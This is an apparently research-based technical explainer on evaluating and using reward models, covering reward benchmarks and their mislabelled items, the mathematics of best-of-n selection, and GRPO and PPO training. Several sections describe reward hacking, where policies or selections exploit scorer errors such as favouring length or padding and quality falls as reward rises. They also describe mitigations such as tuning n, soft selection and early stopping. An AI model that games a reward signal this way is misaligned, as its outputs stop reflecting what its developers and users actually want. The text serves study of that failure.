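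RM-Bench tests whether a scorer can judge a response's substance regardless of its style. In most domains, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response, and each comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. "Hard accuracy" is the scorer's accuracy on pairs in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style. One of the best scorers of 2024 got 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, a scorer gave 4.48 to a correct sentence, 4.47 to the same sentence with one crucial word wrong, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

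Frick and colleagues' benchmark, PPE, combines the same-model pairs described above with 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. *JudgeBench* (2024), the test of objective correctness on hard problems, has only 350 pairs. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey, reports that reward models at first scored 59% to 64% on it. Skywork-Reward-V2's scorers have since passed 70%.

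These benchmarks remain the usual choice in late 2026. *RM-OPD* (2026), which trains reasoning judges, reports results on both versions of RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and on newer benchmarks such as Themis-CodeRewardBench for code. Other recent benchmarks cover needs that the general ones miss. *UXBench Pro* (2026) argues that existing tests measure correctness or general usefulness but not whether a scorer captures what different users want.

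It isn't clear how much a second general benchmark adds to the first. Malik and colleagues compared 17 of their own scorers on five benchmark scores and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 between those scores, whereas Liu and colleagues found much weaker agreement among leading open scorers. Both results can be right, because Malik and colleagues included scorers deliberately trained on reversed labels, which fail every test and so raise the correlations. Benchmarks are less consistent in ranking good scorers than in identifying terrible ones.

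### When the benchmark is wrong

If a test label is wrong, a scorer is marked wrong for choosing the better answer. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined 450 suspicious pairs from the 8,552 in the test set of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of the labels wrong, but only 38 were wrong according to all three language models consulted, so the count depends heavily on the judge.

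*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for bad labels. Stronger models should agree with a correct label more often than weaker ones, even on a hard question. If they agree less often, the label is probably wrong. GPT-5.4 judged that 81% of the 874 questions flagged by this method were mislabelled or had no single best answer.

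Some parts of the benchmarks have many questions with bad labels. The method flagged 21% of RewardBench 2's items on precise instruction following and 7% to 10% in the four other domains it covered (it didn't cover Ties). In RM-Bench, it flagged 32% of the hard chat pairs but 3% or less in math. Many of the bad labels come from mechanical rules. For example, RM-Bench can pair a terse correct answer with a detailed one containing a small planted error, and a reader might reasonably prefer the detailed one.

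The audit also casts doubt on the leaderboard. In Malik and colleagues' comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2's 8B Llama scorer got 84.1 on RewardBench 2, two points ahead of the next model. It agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference benchmarks, while other reward models agreed with 38%. If those rates hold within RewardBench 2, the extra agreement would account for about four points of the scorer's average, more than its two-point lead.

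Land and Bikel can't say why this happens. Skywork's developers removed training pairs that overlapped with benchmark prompts, but their models may still have learned the benchmarks' labelling habits from related public data, or the developers may have favoured versions that scored well on the benchmarks. Private test pairs avoid both problems, provided the developer doesn't repeatedly use the same pairs to choose between versions.

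### Do benchmark scores predict best-of-n results?

Malik and colleagues compared the RewardBench 2 scores of 113 reward models with how well those models picked responses. A policy model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests, covering math, code, factual knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. The team then graded the response each reward model scored highest. The reward models' average grades had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

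Among the individual domains, factuality had the highest correlation with the overall result, and math scores were particularly good predictors of how well a scorer picked answers in math and code. Nathan Lambert, one of the benchmark's creators, told VentureBeat in *Your AI models are failing in production* that developers can use the benchmark to choose a scorer for their own domain when selecting responses or filtering data.

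Even with a correlation of 0.87 across a wide range of scorers, the benchmark can rank two similar scorers in the wrong order. One scorer got 67.1 on the benchmark and picked responses that averaged 50.0, while another got 60.0 and picked responses that averaged 53.6. These responses all came from one fairly weak policy. Malik and colleagues tried stronger policies, but these answered so many questions correctly that the choice of scorer made less difference.

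Benchmark rankings match downstream results less closely in some specialised settings. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, found a rank correlation of 0.63 between RewardBench 2 and best-of-n results in that field, compared with 0.70 for its own scores. That difference is too small to show which benchmark predicts the results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether scorers can follow an individual user's preferences. Its rankings correlated at only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, and two rival benchmarks had lower correlations.

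### Seventeen PPO runs

Malik and colleagues also used 17 scorers to train the same Tulu policy with PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Tulu 3 8B DPO, an existing model trained on the Tulu preference data, averaged 60.3. The table shows seven of the runs, and "SFT" in it means the model after supervised fine-tuning.

| Scorer's base model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
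|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B after reinforcement learning | Tulu and Skywork | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, three epochs at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, with reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

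Very poor scorers produced very poor policies, but above a modest benchmark score, higher scores did not lead to better policies. Nine scorers with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The scorer damaged by too much training at a high learning rate did as well as the best of them.

The large differences came from how well the scorer matched the policy. The three scorers built on Llama 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark and best-of-16 results of all 17, but the policies trained with them scored only 54.5 to 56.4. A match takes more than a shared pretrained model, since Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Prompts also mattered. Two Tulu-based scorers trained only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differed from those in the PPO run, produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5.

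Malik and colleagues didn't establish why a mismatch hurts. They repeated the runs for the top-scoring mismatched scorers with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. Huo and colleagues had more success with a similar mismatch. They used a scorer built on Llama 8B Instruct to train a policy that they had fine-tuned from the pretrained Llama, and the trained policy's responses beat those of the starting policy 57.3% of the time. They didn't try a scorer from the policy's own lineage, which might have done better.

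Huo and colleagues also report a stronger link between test results and PPO results. They trained ten scorers and ran their hidden-state classifiers on each. For all six qualities they tested, such as correctness, the classifiers' accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the win rate of the policy trained with each scorer. But the scorers came from two base models and differed mainly in their number of training pairs, which ranged from 50,000 to 400,000, so both measures may simply have improved with more data.

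### Copy the recipe, not the checkpoint

For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to train a model from the policy's own lineage using the data and training settings of the leaderboard's top scorer, rather than download the top scorer itself. For best-of-n, downloading it is reasonable because a mismatch in lineage did no visible harm.

Following this advice takes little compute with a small scorer, but the evidence for it is narrow. Every PPO run started from the same policy, and every scorer used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. The study therefore has no PPO results for scorers built on Qwen or Gemma. The lineage finding is based on only three scorers, all from one base model. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from several settings for each scorer, which may have hidden differences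 in how easily the runs went wrong.

Some developers use a downloaded scorer without retraining it. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, used Skywork-Reward-V2's 8B Qwen scorer this way for reinforcement learning. A developer who does this should compare the downloaded scorer with one from the policy's own lineage in a short training run.

### An order of tests for a new scorer

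The first and easiest test is to measure pairwise accuracy on at least 1,000 held-out pairs, with separate results for each subject the policy will be used on. Pairs of the policy's own responses are the most useful. A public benchmark can then show whether the scorer is obviously weak in an area such as safety.

Next, the developer can alter the responses in ways that shouldn't change the result. With a verdict model or reasoning judge, the developer can swap the order of the responses and count how often the winner changes. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so order has no effect, but length can still affect its scores. The developer might pad the twelve-minute egg answer with three sentences about the nutritional value of eggs and check that it still scores below the six-minute one. If padding the rejected responses lowers accuracy from 80% to 65%, the scorer is rewarding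 length. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests scorers on altered inputs, found that chat pairs from the original RewardBench seemed to reveal more weaknesses than those from RM-Bench, even though RM-Bench looks harder.

A best-of-n trial shows whether the scorer can find good responses among many similar ones. The developer samples 16 or 32 responses per prompt from the policy and has the scorer pick one. A gold evaluator, or an answer key where one exists, then grades the picks. Frick and colleagues mostly left out prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, since these reveal little about the scorer. Two simple baselines are a random pick and the longest response. The developer can also plot the grade as n grows from 1 to 32. If the grade starts to fall, the scorer is picking responses that score well because of its errors.

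The last test is a short training run with the real policy and prompts. Best-of-n can't replace it, because in the PPO results above, the scorer that made the best picks of all 17 barely improved the policy. The developer should have the gold evaluator compare the policy with its starting version at regular intervals, because a rising reward is weak evidence that the policy is improving.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B policy with each of two reasoning judges whose accuracy differed by less than a point on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. The problem was partly visible in the judges' written reasons. On RewardBench 2, the judge used in the failed run missed the real difference between the responses in 37% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20% for the other judge.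 Anyone testing a reasoning judge should therefore read a sample of its explanations before starting the run.

The trial should also test skills that the scorer isn't meant to change. When Rufus-Air's developers trained the model on HH-RLHF's prompts without filtering them, it became noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding.

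## Picking the best of several responses with the scorer

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the program shows the user only the one with the highest score. For the egg question with n = 16, the policy might write eleven answers near six minutes, three near twelve and two that never give a time.

### Answering users and making training data

Because best-of-n doesn't retrain the policy, a developer can replace the scorer at any time or use a different one for each subject. But every question takes n generations and n ratings. Pan points out that a large scorer uses compute only during training if it just trains a policy, but uses it on every query if it helps to answer them.

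Rejection sampling does the extra sampling during training. The developer runs best-of-n on a large set of prompts and fine-tunes the policy to imitate the highest-scoring response to each. With 10,000 prompts and n = 16, the policy writes 160,000 responses and trains on 10,000 of them. Afterwards it needs only one sample per question, and the developer can repeat the process with the improved policy. Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 models on best-of-n responses, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

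Rejection sampling has to pick the best response separately for each prompt, because scores aren't comparable between prompts. Keeping the 10,000 highest-scoring responses out of 160,000 would fill the training set with responses to prompts whose scores run high. Training on the selected responses also builds the scorer's errors into the policy. If the scorer overrates padding, a developer who uses it only to pick answers for users can replace it, but one who has trained on the responses it picked must also retrain the policy.

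### From pairwise accuracy to expected gain

A scorer with 75% pairwise accuracy misranks a quarter of random pairs, yet it can still pick a good response out of sixteen. To estimate how good, assume that the scores and true qualities of the policy's responses to one prompt are jointly normal: each follows a bell curve, and a correlation ρ links them. If s is a response's score and q its quality, both in standard deviations from their averages, then

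q = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) e,

where e is a standard normal error independent of s. Picking the highest score makes s large but leaves e at zero on average. So

expected gain in quality = ρ × m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal numbers, about 1.77 for n = 16. A perfect scorer gains the full 1.77 standard deviations, and an imperfect one gains the fraction ρ of that.

Pairwise accuracy reveals ρ. Take two random responses, and let d be the difference between their scores and g the difference between their qualities. The scorer ranks the pair correctly when d and g have the same sign. As before, g is a mix of d and an independent error, so each pair is a point on a plane with d on one axis and the error on the other, and every direction from the centre is equally likely. The lines d = 0 and g = 0 cross at the centre. The signs differ only in two opposite wedges between those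 lines, each with an angle of arccos ρ. Together they cover a share arccos(ρ)/π of all directions, which gives

pairwise accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

At 75% accuracy, ρ is 0.71, so the expected gain with sixteen responses is 0.71 × 1.77, or 1.25 standard deviations. At 70%, ρ is 0.59 and the gain is 1.04.

| Pairwise accuracy | ρ | Gain, n = 4 | Gain, n = 16 | Gain, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
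| 60% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.04 | 1.38 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.43 | 1.90 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.68 | 2.23 |

A response 1.25 standard deviations above average is better than about 89% of the policy's responses. Each fourfold increase in the number of samples adds a smaller gain than the last. A scorer with 70% accuracy would need about 37 samples to match a scorer with 75% accuracy using 16.

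The winning response's score overstates its quality. When a scorer that ranks 75% of pairs correctly picks from sixteen responses, the winner's score averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, but its quality averages only 1.25 above. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. In the normal model the curse is harmless, because expected quality still rises with every extra response.

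### Where the calculation fails

The accuracy in the formula is how often the scorer picks the truly better of two responses from the policy, which developers rarely know. Noisy labels make a scorer look worse than it is. If each label is right 84% of the time, independently of the scorer's mistakes, a measured accuracy of 75% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 87%. Test pairs from two different models make a scorer look better than it is, since they are usually easier to judge.

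The gain also depends on how much the policy's responses differ. A scorer cannot pick a correct answer to a hard question if every response is wrong, and if the policy writes nearly the same answer sixteen times, the best one will be barely better than the rest.

The most serious problem is that a single correlation may not hold across the whole range of scores. Pairwise accuracy mostly reflects ordinary responses, but best-of-n selects the highest-scoring one. On average, the winner of 16 responses is at the 94th percentile of scores and the winner of 512 is at the 99.8th, and a test set contains few examples with scores that high.

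Suppose one response in 200 contains something that makes the scorer give it the top score regardless of quality. Only about 1% of random pairs include such a response, so the flaw lowers pairwise accuracy by at most one percentage point. But the chance that such a response is among the samples and wins is 8% with n = 16 and 92% with n = 512. A good benchmark score is therefore decent evidence that the scorer will choose well for small n, as in the best-of-16 experiment by Malik and colleagues, and much weaker evidence for large n.

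### How far selection moves the policy

Best-of-n changes the distribution of responses that users see. The usual formula for the KL divergence from the original distribution is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural). For n = 1,000 it is only 5.9 nats.

The derivation starts by ranking all the policy's possible responses by score, with u as a response's percentile, from 0 to 1. A random response is equally likely to have any value of u. The best of n falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's probability density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over winners, which is log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

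Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. The derivation treats every percentile as a different response, but a single likely response covers a range of percentiles, and moving the winner within that range doesn't change the text the user sees. In their simplest example, the policy has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. With n = 16, best-of-n returns the good one almost every time. The divergence is then about log 2, or 0.69 nats, which it can never exceed. The formula gives 1.84 nats and keeps growing with n.

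The formula is nearly exact when the sampled responses rarely repeat. Beirami and colleagues showed that if no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and δ = one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. Long answers easily meet this condition, unlike one-word answers.

They also proved that, when the scorer itself is the judge, the winner beats a fresh response from the same policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. This is because the fresh response is as likely as any of the other sixteen to score highest of all seventeen. The rate is lower when judged by true quality, at about 83% for a 75% scorer under the normal model.

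### The compute bill

As a rule of thumb, a language model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. An 8B policy that writes sixteen 300-token responses to a 100-token prompt reads the prompt once and writes 4,800 tokens, which takes about 78 trillion operations. As in the earlier comparison, a scalar reward model reads 6,400 tokens to score these responses, and a verdict model that judges pairs in both orders reads 21,000.

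| Scorer | Operations to score (trillions) | Total with generation (trillions) | Scorer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B scalar | 13 | 91 | 14% |
| 8B scalar | 102 | 181 | 57% |
| 1B verdict | 42 | 120 | 35% |
| 8B verdict | 336 | 414 | 81% |

Generating one response without scoring it takes 6.4 trillion operations. Best-of-16 takes about 14 times as much compute with the 1B scalar scorer and about 65 times as much with the 8B verdict model. The waiting time grows much less, because the sixteen responses can be generated in parallel and scoring adds little delay.

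A developer can use the compute saved by a small scorer to generate more responses. Generating 32 responses and scoring them with the 1B model takes the same 181 trillion operations as generating 16 and scoring them with an 8B scalar scorer. Under the normal model, if the 8B scorer is 75% accurate, the 1B scorer needs to be only about 71% accurate to do equally well. However, choosing from more responses with the smaller scorer means relying more on its highest scores, which are its least reliable.

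### Skywork-Reward-V2 with up to 32 responses

Liu and colleagues tested their eight scorers on the five tasks in PPE's set of correctness questions. The accuracy of the chosen answers rose with n for every scorer on every task, except for the 1.7B scorer on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

Size alone can't explain the exception, because the 0.6B and 1B scorers did improve on GPQA. Scorers this small may be barely able to judge such answers, in which case it is random which of them improve.

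Liu and colleagues also report results on the best-of-n part of RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. Their 0.6B scorer averaged 68.8% and their main 8B Llama scorer averaged 82.5%, compared with 66.1% for GPT-4o.

### When more samples hurt

On a question with a right answer, best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analysed this contest. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong responses follow separate bell curves, with averages μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly

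μ + σ√(2 log n).

With few samples, the group with the higher average tends to win. With many, the group with the wider spread does. If correct responses score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate turning point:

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

On grade-school maths problems answered by an 8B Llama model, Skywork's 1.7B scorer gave correct responses an average score of 4.2 with a variance of 1.9, and wrong ones an average of 1.1 with a variance of 5.3. With these values, the formula gives a turning point of about 280 samples. This estimate is only rough, because the formula leaves out how many of the responses are correct and the averages don't show differences between problems.

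Even when accuracy keeps rising with more responses, an imperfect scorer slows progress. If a policy is right 10% of the time and an answer key picks the response, the failure rate falls from 19% with n = 16 responses to 0.1% with n = 64. That decline is exponential in n, but with a learned scorer and bell-shaped scores, the failure rate falls only as a power of n.

Yano and colleagues tested several scorers on 2,878 problem-policy pairs in maths and programming, with 10,000 stored responses per pair. The table shows the percentage of winners that were correct, for all problems and for those where the team identified reward hacking, meaning that accuracy eventually fell as n grew.

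| Skywork-Reward-V2 scorer | All, n = 32 | All, n = 8,192 | Hacked problems, n = 32 | Hacked problems, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 33.1 | 37.5 | 25.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.5 | 39.5 | 15.7 | 4.9 |

With 256 times as many samples, the 8B scorer gained six points overall, but its accuracy on the hacked problems fell by two thirds. The fall is this large partly because of how the team chose the problems. The largest n also exaggerates it, because a draw of 8,192 from 10,000 responses usually includes the highest-scoring one, so each problem's result depends heavily on that response.

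If scores follow a bell curve, accuracy should eventually fall as n grows when correct responses have a higher average score but wrong ones have a wider spread. This condition held in 71% of the cases, yet average accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192. Many of the turning points may lie beyond any practical n, or the bell curve may describe the extreme scores poorly. It often fits poorly overall. For the 1.7B scorer on one set of maths problems, a normal curve passed a test of fit for 45% of the score distributions for correct responses and 23% of those for wrong ones.

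Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found a much earlier decline. They sampled up to 512 responses per question from a 3B Llama model. On the grade-school maths test GSM8K, accuracy with a scorer from the OpenAssistant project peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 responses. On a set of hard reasoning tasks outside mathematics, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with Skywork's 0.6B and 1B scorers, which did worse than the OpenAssistant scorer.

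The contrast with Skywork's own curves probably has more than one cause. Liu and colleagues stopped at 32 responses, well short of 512. Yu and colleagues also required answers in a fixed format, and in one example the scorer ranked a long, wrong solution first out of a thousand even though it ignored the format. Difficulty matters too. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) reports that best-of-n became less reliable on hard prompts as n increased, but the experiment was small and used movie reviews and a 270-million-parameter model.

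### Softer selection and earlier stopping

If average true quality starts to fall as n grows, the simplest remedy is to choose a smaller n. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality has at most one turning point as n grows, so a developer who finds a peak needn't look for a second one. Their HedgeTune method finds the peak from a single batch of responses that have both ordinary scores and ratings from a gold evaluator. It converts each score to a percentile u, then weights the gold ratings by n·uⁿ⁻¹, the probability density of the winning response's percentile. This gives the expected quality for any n without sampling more responses.

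Soft best-of-n keeps n fixed but doesn't always pick the highest-scoring response. It picks response i at random with probability proportional to exp(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is the score and λ sets how strongly the scores affect the choice. With scores of 1.9, 1.5 and −0.4, the probabilities are 56%, 38% and 6% at λ = 1, and 77%, 23% and 0.1% at λ = 3. At λ = 0 all responses are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

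Khalaf and colleagues tried both remedies with 44-million-parameter scorers, some trained on data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. Where quality rose and then fell, tuning either n or λ kept it near the peak. In some runs the scorer's ratings conflicted with the gold evaluator's from the start, and the best setting was λ = 0, which means not using the scorer at all. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a simplified mathematical model. With a badly wrong scorer, results are best at a finite n and a particular degree of softness, while a good scorer keeps helping as n grows. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends the softened approach to a weighted combination of several scorers.

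A developer who can tune n may not need a more elaborate selection method. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal for win rate when the scorer rarely misranks random pairs. They also describe a regularised variant whose guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows, which would help someone who can't tune n. Both results are theoretical, and tuning n still requires gold ratings.

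Yu and colleagues kept n large but penalised unfamiliar responses. They trained a small network to predict the scorer's hidden states on typical responses from the policy. When the network predicts badly, the response is probably unlike those it was trained on, so they lower its score. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy at n = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%, higher than the scorer alone reached at any n tested. Training the network takes only prompts and the policy's responses, with no preference labels.

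However, the penalty did not make up for a bad scorer. On the hard reasoning tasks, choosing by the penalty alone gave 22.1% accuracy at n = 512, and adding the scorer lowered this to 11.0%. Some of the gain on GSM8K may come from enforcing the answer format, because responses that ignore the format are unusual.

A fixed n can be too large for one question and too small for another, so Yano and colleagues' program adjusts n for each question. After 32 responses, it starts fitting two overlapping bell curves to the scores, on the assumption that the curve with the higher scores represents correct answers. If the curve with the lower scores is wider, the program estimates the turning point n* and stops sampling once it has that many responses.

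With a maximum of 8,192 samples and the three Skywork scorers in the table, the stopping rule saved 21% to 28% of the samples and changed overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points. On the hacked problems, it raised the 1.7B scorer's accuracy from 3.7% to 7.9%, half of the 15.8% that scorer reached with 32 samples and no stopping rule.

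## Training a policy against the scorer with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its first answer is better, which avoids the extra samples that best-of-n needs for every question. The extra computation happens during training, when the program repeats the same short loop hundreds or thousands of times.

### One training step

In GRPO with groups of four, for example, the program draws a batch of prompts, the current policy generates four responses to each, and the scorer then rates every response.

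The program then calculates the KL penalty. For each token, it divides the token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the starting policy and takes the log. If these logs add up to 6 over a response and the penalty's strength β is 0.05, the penalty is 0.3, so a raw score of 2.3 becomes 2.0. Programs differ in where they apply the penalty. In Rane and colleagues' experiments, the PPO runs subtracted it from the reward token by token, while the GRPO runs put it directly into the loss.

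Say the four egg answers end up with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The program turns these into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each response is than the group. The average is 1.0, so the differences from it are 1.0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. Their squares average 0.375, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.61. Dividing each difference by 0.61 gives the advantages:

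1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82.

The second answer's score is exactly average, so the update does not push its probability up or down, even though it scored higher than half the group. This calculation divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size, as in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Some programs divide by one less than the group size, which shrinks the advantages to 1.41, 0, −0.71 and −0.71.

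The update raises the probability of every token in the first answer and lowers that of every token in the last two. GRPO gives all the tokens in a response the same advantage, so a pointless sentence in a good answer also becomes more probable. The useful part becomes distinguishable from the rest only over many groups.

Both PPO and GRPO clip the update. With the common limit of 0.2, the objective stops pushing up the probability of a token with a positive advantage once that probability is 20% higher than when the policy sampled the token, for example 0.36 instead of 0.30. For a token with a negative advantage, it stops pushing the probability down once it is 20% lower. Rane and colleagues point out that clipping doesn't cap how far the policy moves overall, because tokens share the same weights and later batches can push the probabilities further. The KL penalty serves to limit that total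 movement.

The original GRPO loss also averages over the tokens within each response before averaging over responses. Each token in a bad 400-token answer is therefore penalised a quarter as much as each token in a bad 100-token answer, which favours long answers. Averaging over all the tokens in the batch avoids this.

### When the responses are nearly equal

If the four answers are instead almost equally good and score 1.02, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99, the differences from the average and the standard deviation are both a fiftieth of what they were. The advantages are therefore still 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. GRPO updates the policy just as strongly when the best and worst scores differ by 0.03 as when they differ by 1.5, even if the 0.03 is only noise in the scorer.

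Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, split each score into true quality and independent noise, so the variance of the scores is the sum of the two variances. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and true quality in a group of responses has one of 0.6, noise makes up 20% of the variance in the scores. In a group so similar that true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.1, noise makes up 90%. Dividing by the spread of the scores gives both groups the same total weight. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum error in the estimated update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards.

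One remedy is to subtract the average but skip the division. Li and colleagues tried this with an 8B Llama policy and an 8B scalar scorer, using eight responses per prompt. The win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test judged by GPT-4o, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative-writing test. They trained only one policy with each method, so some of the gain may be due to chance. In mathematics, where the reward came from an exact check of the answer, skipping the division made little difference, as expected if the noise explanation is right.

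Noise in the rewards can also make training fail. In *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025), a study of search, this happened with random variation as small as 0.00001. When all the responses in a group deserved the same reward, dividing by the spread of their rewards magnified this variation to the size of a real difference. Subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing fixed the problem.

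*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) argues that the division makes training more stable by evening out the size of the updates across prompts. Removing it can also hurt training when a run combines several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of outputs had the right format, compared with none when the division was removed.

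As a compromise, a program can divide by the spread of the whole batch instead of each group, which sets a common scale but leaves groups with similar scores with small advantages. It can also set a minimum for the divisor. With a minimum of 0.1, the four nearly equal answers get advantages of 0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. Most programs already have such a minimum, but only to avoid dividing by zero, so it is usually far too low to help with noise. For a single learned scorer, dropping the division or raising the minimum seems the better default.

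### PPO's value function

PPO doesn't need a group, because its baseline comes from the value function, which predicts the final score after each token. If the prediction is 1.2 after "boil it for" and −0.3 after "boil it for twelve", PPO assigns most of the penalty to the word "twelve". In practice, PPO blends these one-step changes with the differences between the predictions and the final score, because the predictions are often wrong.

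PPO's value function lets it assign credit within a response, which GRPO can't do, and learn from a single response to each prompt. But the value function is a second large network, and it has to be trained while the policy is already using it. In Nikulkov's runs, an ordinary value function took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. Freezing the policy for 25 steps while the value function trained gave worse results than training both together.

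Nikulkov's scorers give usable scores for partial responses, so one frozen model can serve as both scorer and value function. This cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%, with similar scores on validation prompts. In a variant that trained a small adapter for the value function, a language model judged the resulting policy better than the ordinary one in 33.7% of comparisons and worse in 34.3%.

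### Why an accurate scorer can teach slowly

Pairwise accuracy measures how often a reward model scores the better response higher, but not how much higher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the size of this gap affects how fast a policy learns. They measure the gap by reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt.

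A policy with only two possible answers shows why. It writes A with probability p = σ(θ) and B otherwise, where θ is its one adjustable parameter. The expected score is p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B, and its slope with respect to θ is

p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B).

The variance of the score is p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)². The size of the slope is therefore √(p(1 − p) × variance), so the slope is close to zero when the variance is. With p = 0.5 and a gap of 2 between the scores, the slope is 0.5. It falls to 0.005 if the gap shrinks to 0.02, and to about 0.02 if the gap stays at 2 but the policy writes A only 1% of the time. A policy can therefore learn slowly because the scores are too close together, or because the scorer separates responses that the policy rarely writes.

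Razin and colleagues proved a version of this for language models in general. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the average variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes that minimum ten times longer. They also proved that training against a perfectly accurate scorer can be arbitrarily slower than training against one that is almost always wrong, provided the inaccurate scorer gives its top score to a good response. That proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible response.

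To test the idea, the researchers used a public scorer called ArmoRM as the gold evaluator and Pythia, a 2.8B model, as the policy. They trained five scorers on ArmoRM's labels, varying the share of pairs that came from the policy's responses. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which keeps every ranking but nearly removes the gaps between scores on those prompts. They then put all the scorers on the same overall scale.

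| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the original dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policies were trained with RLOO, which uses the average score of the other responses as a baseline, much like GRPO, but doesn't divide by the spread. Quality, as measured by ArmoRM, rose much more slowly with the shrunken scorer than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect scorer even beat training on ArmoRM itself, but the advantage didn't last because the gains from imperfect scorers levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

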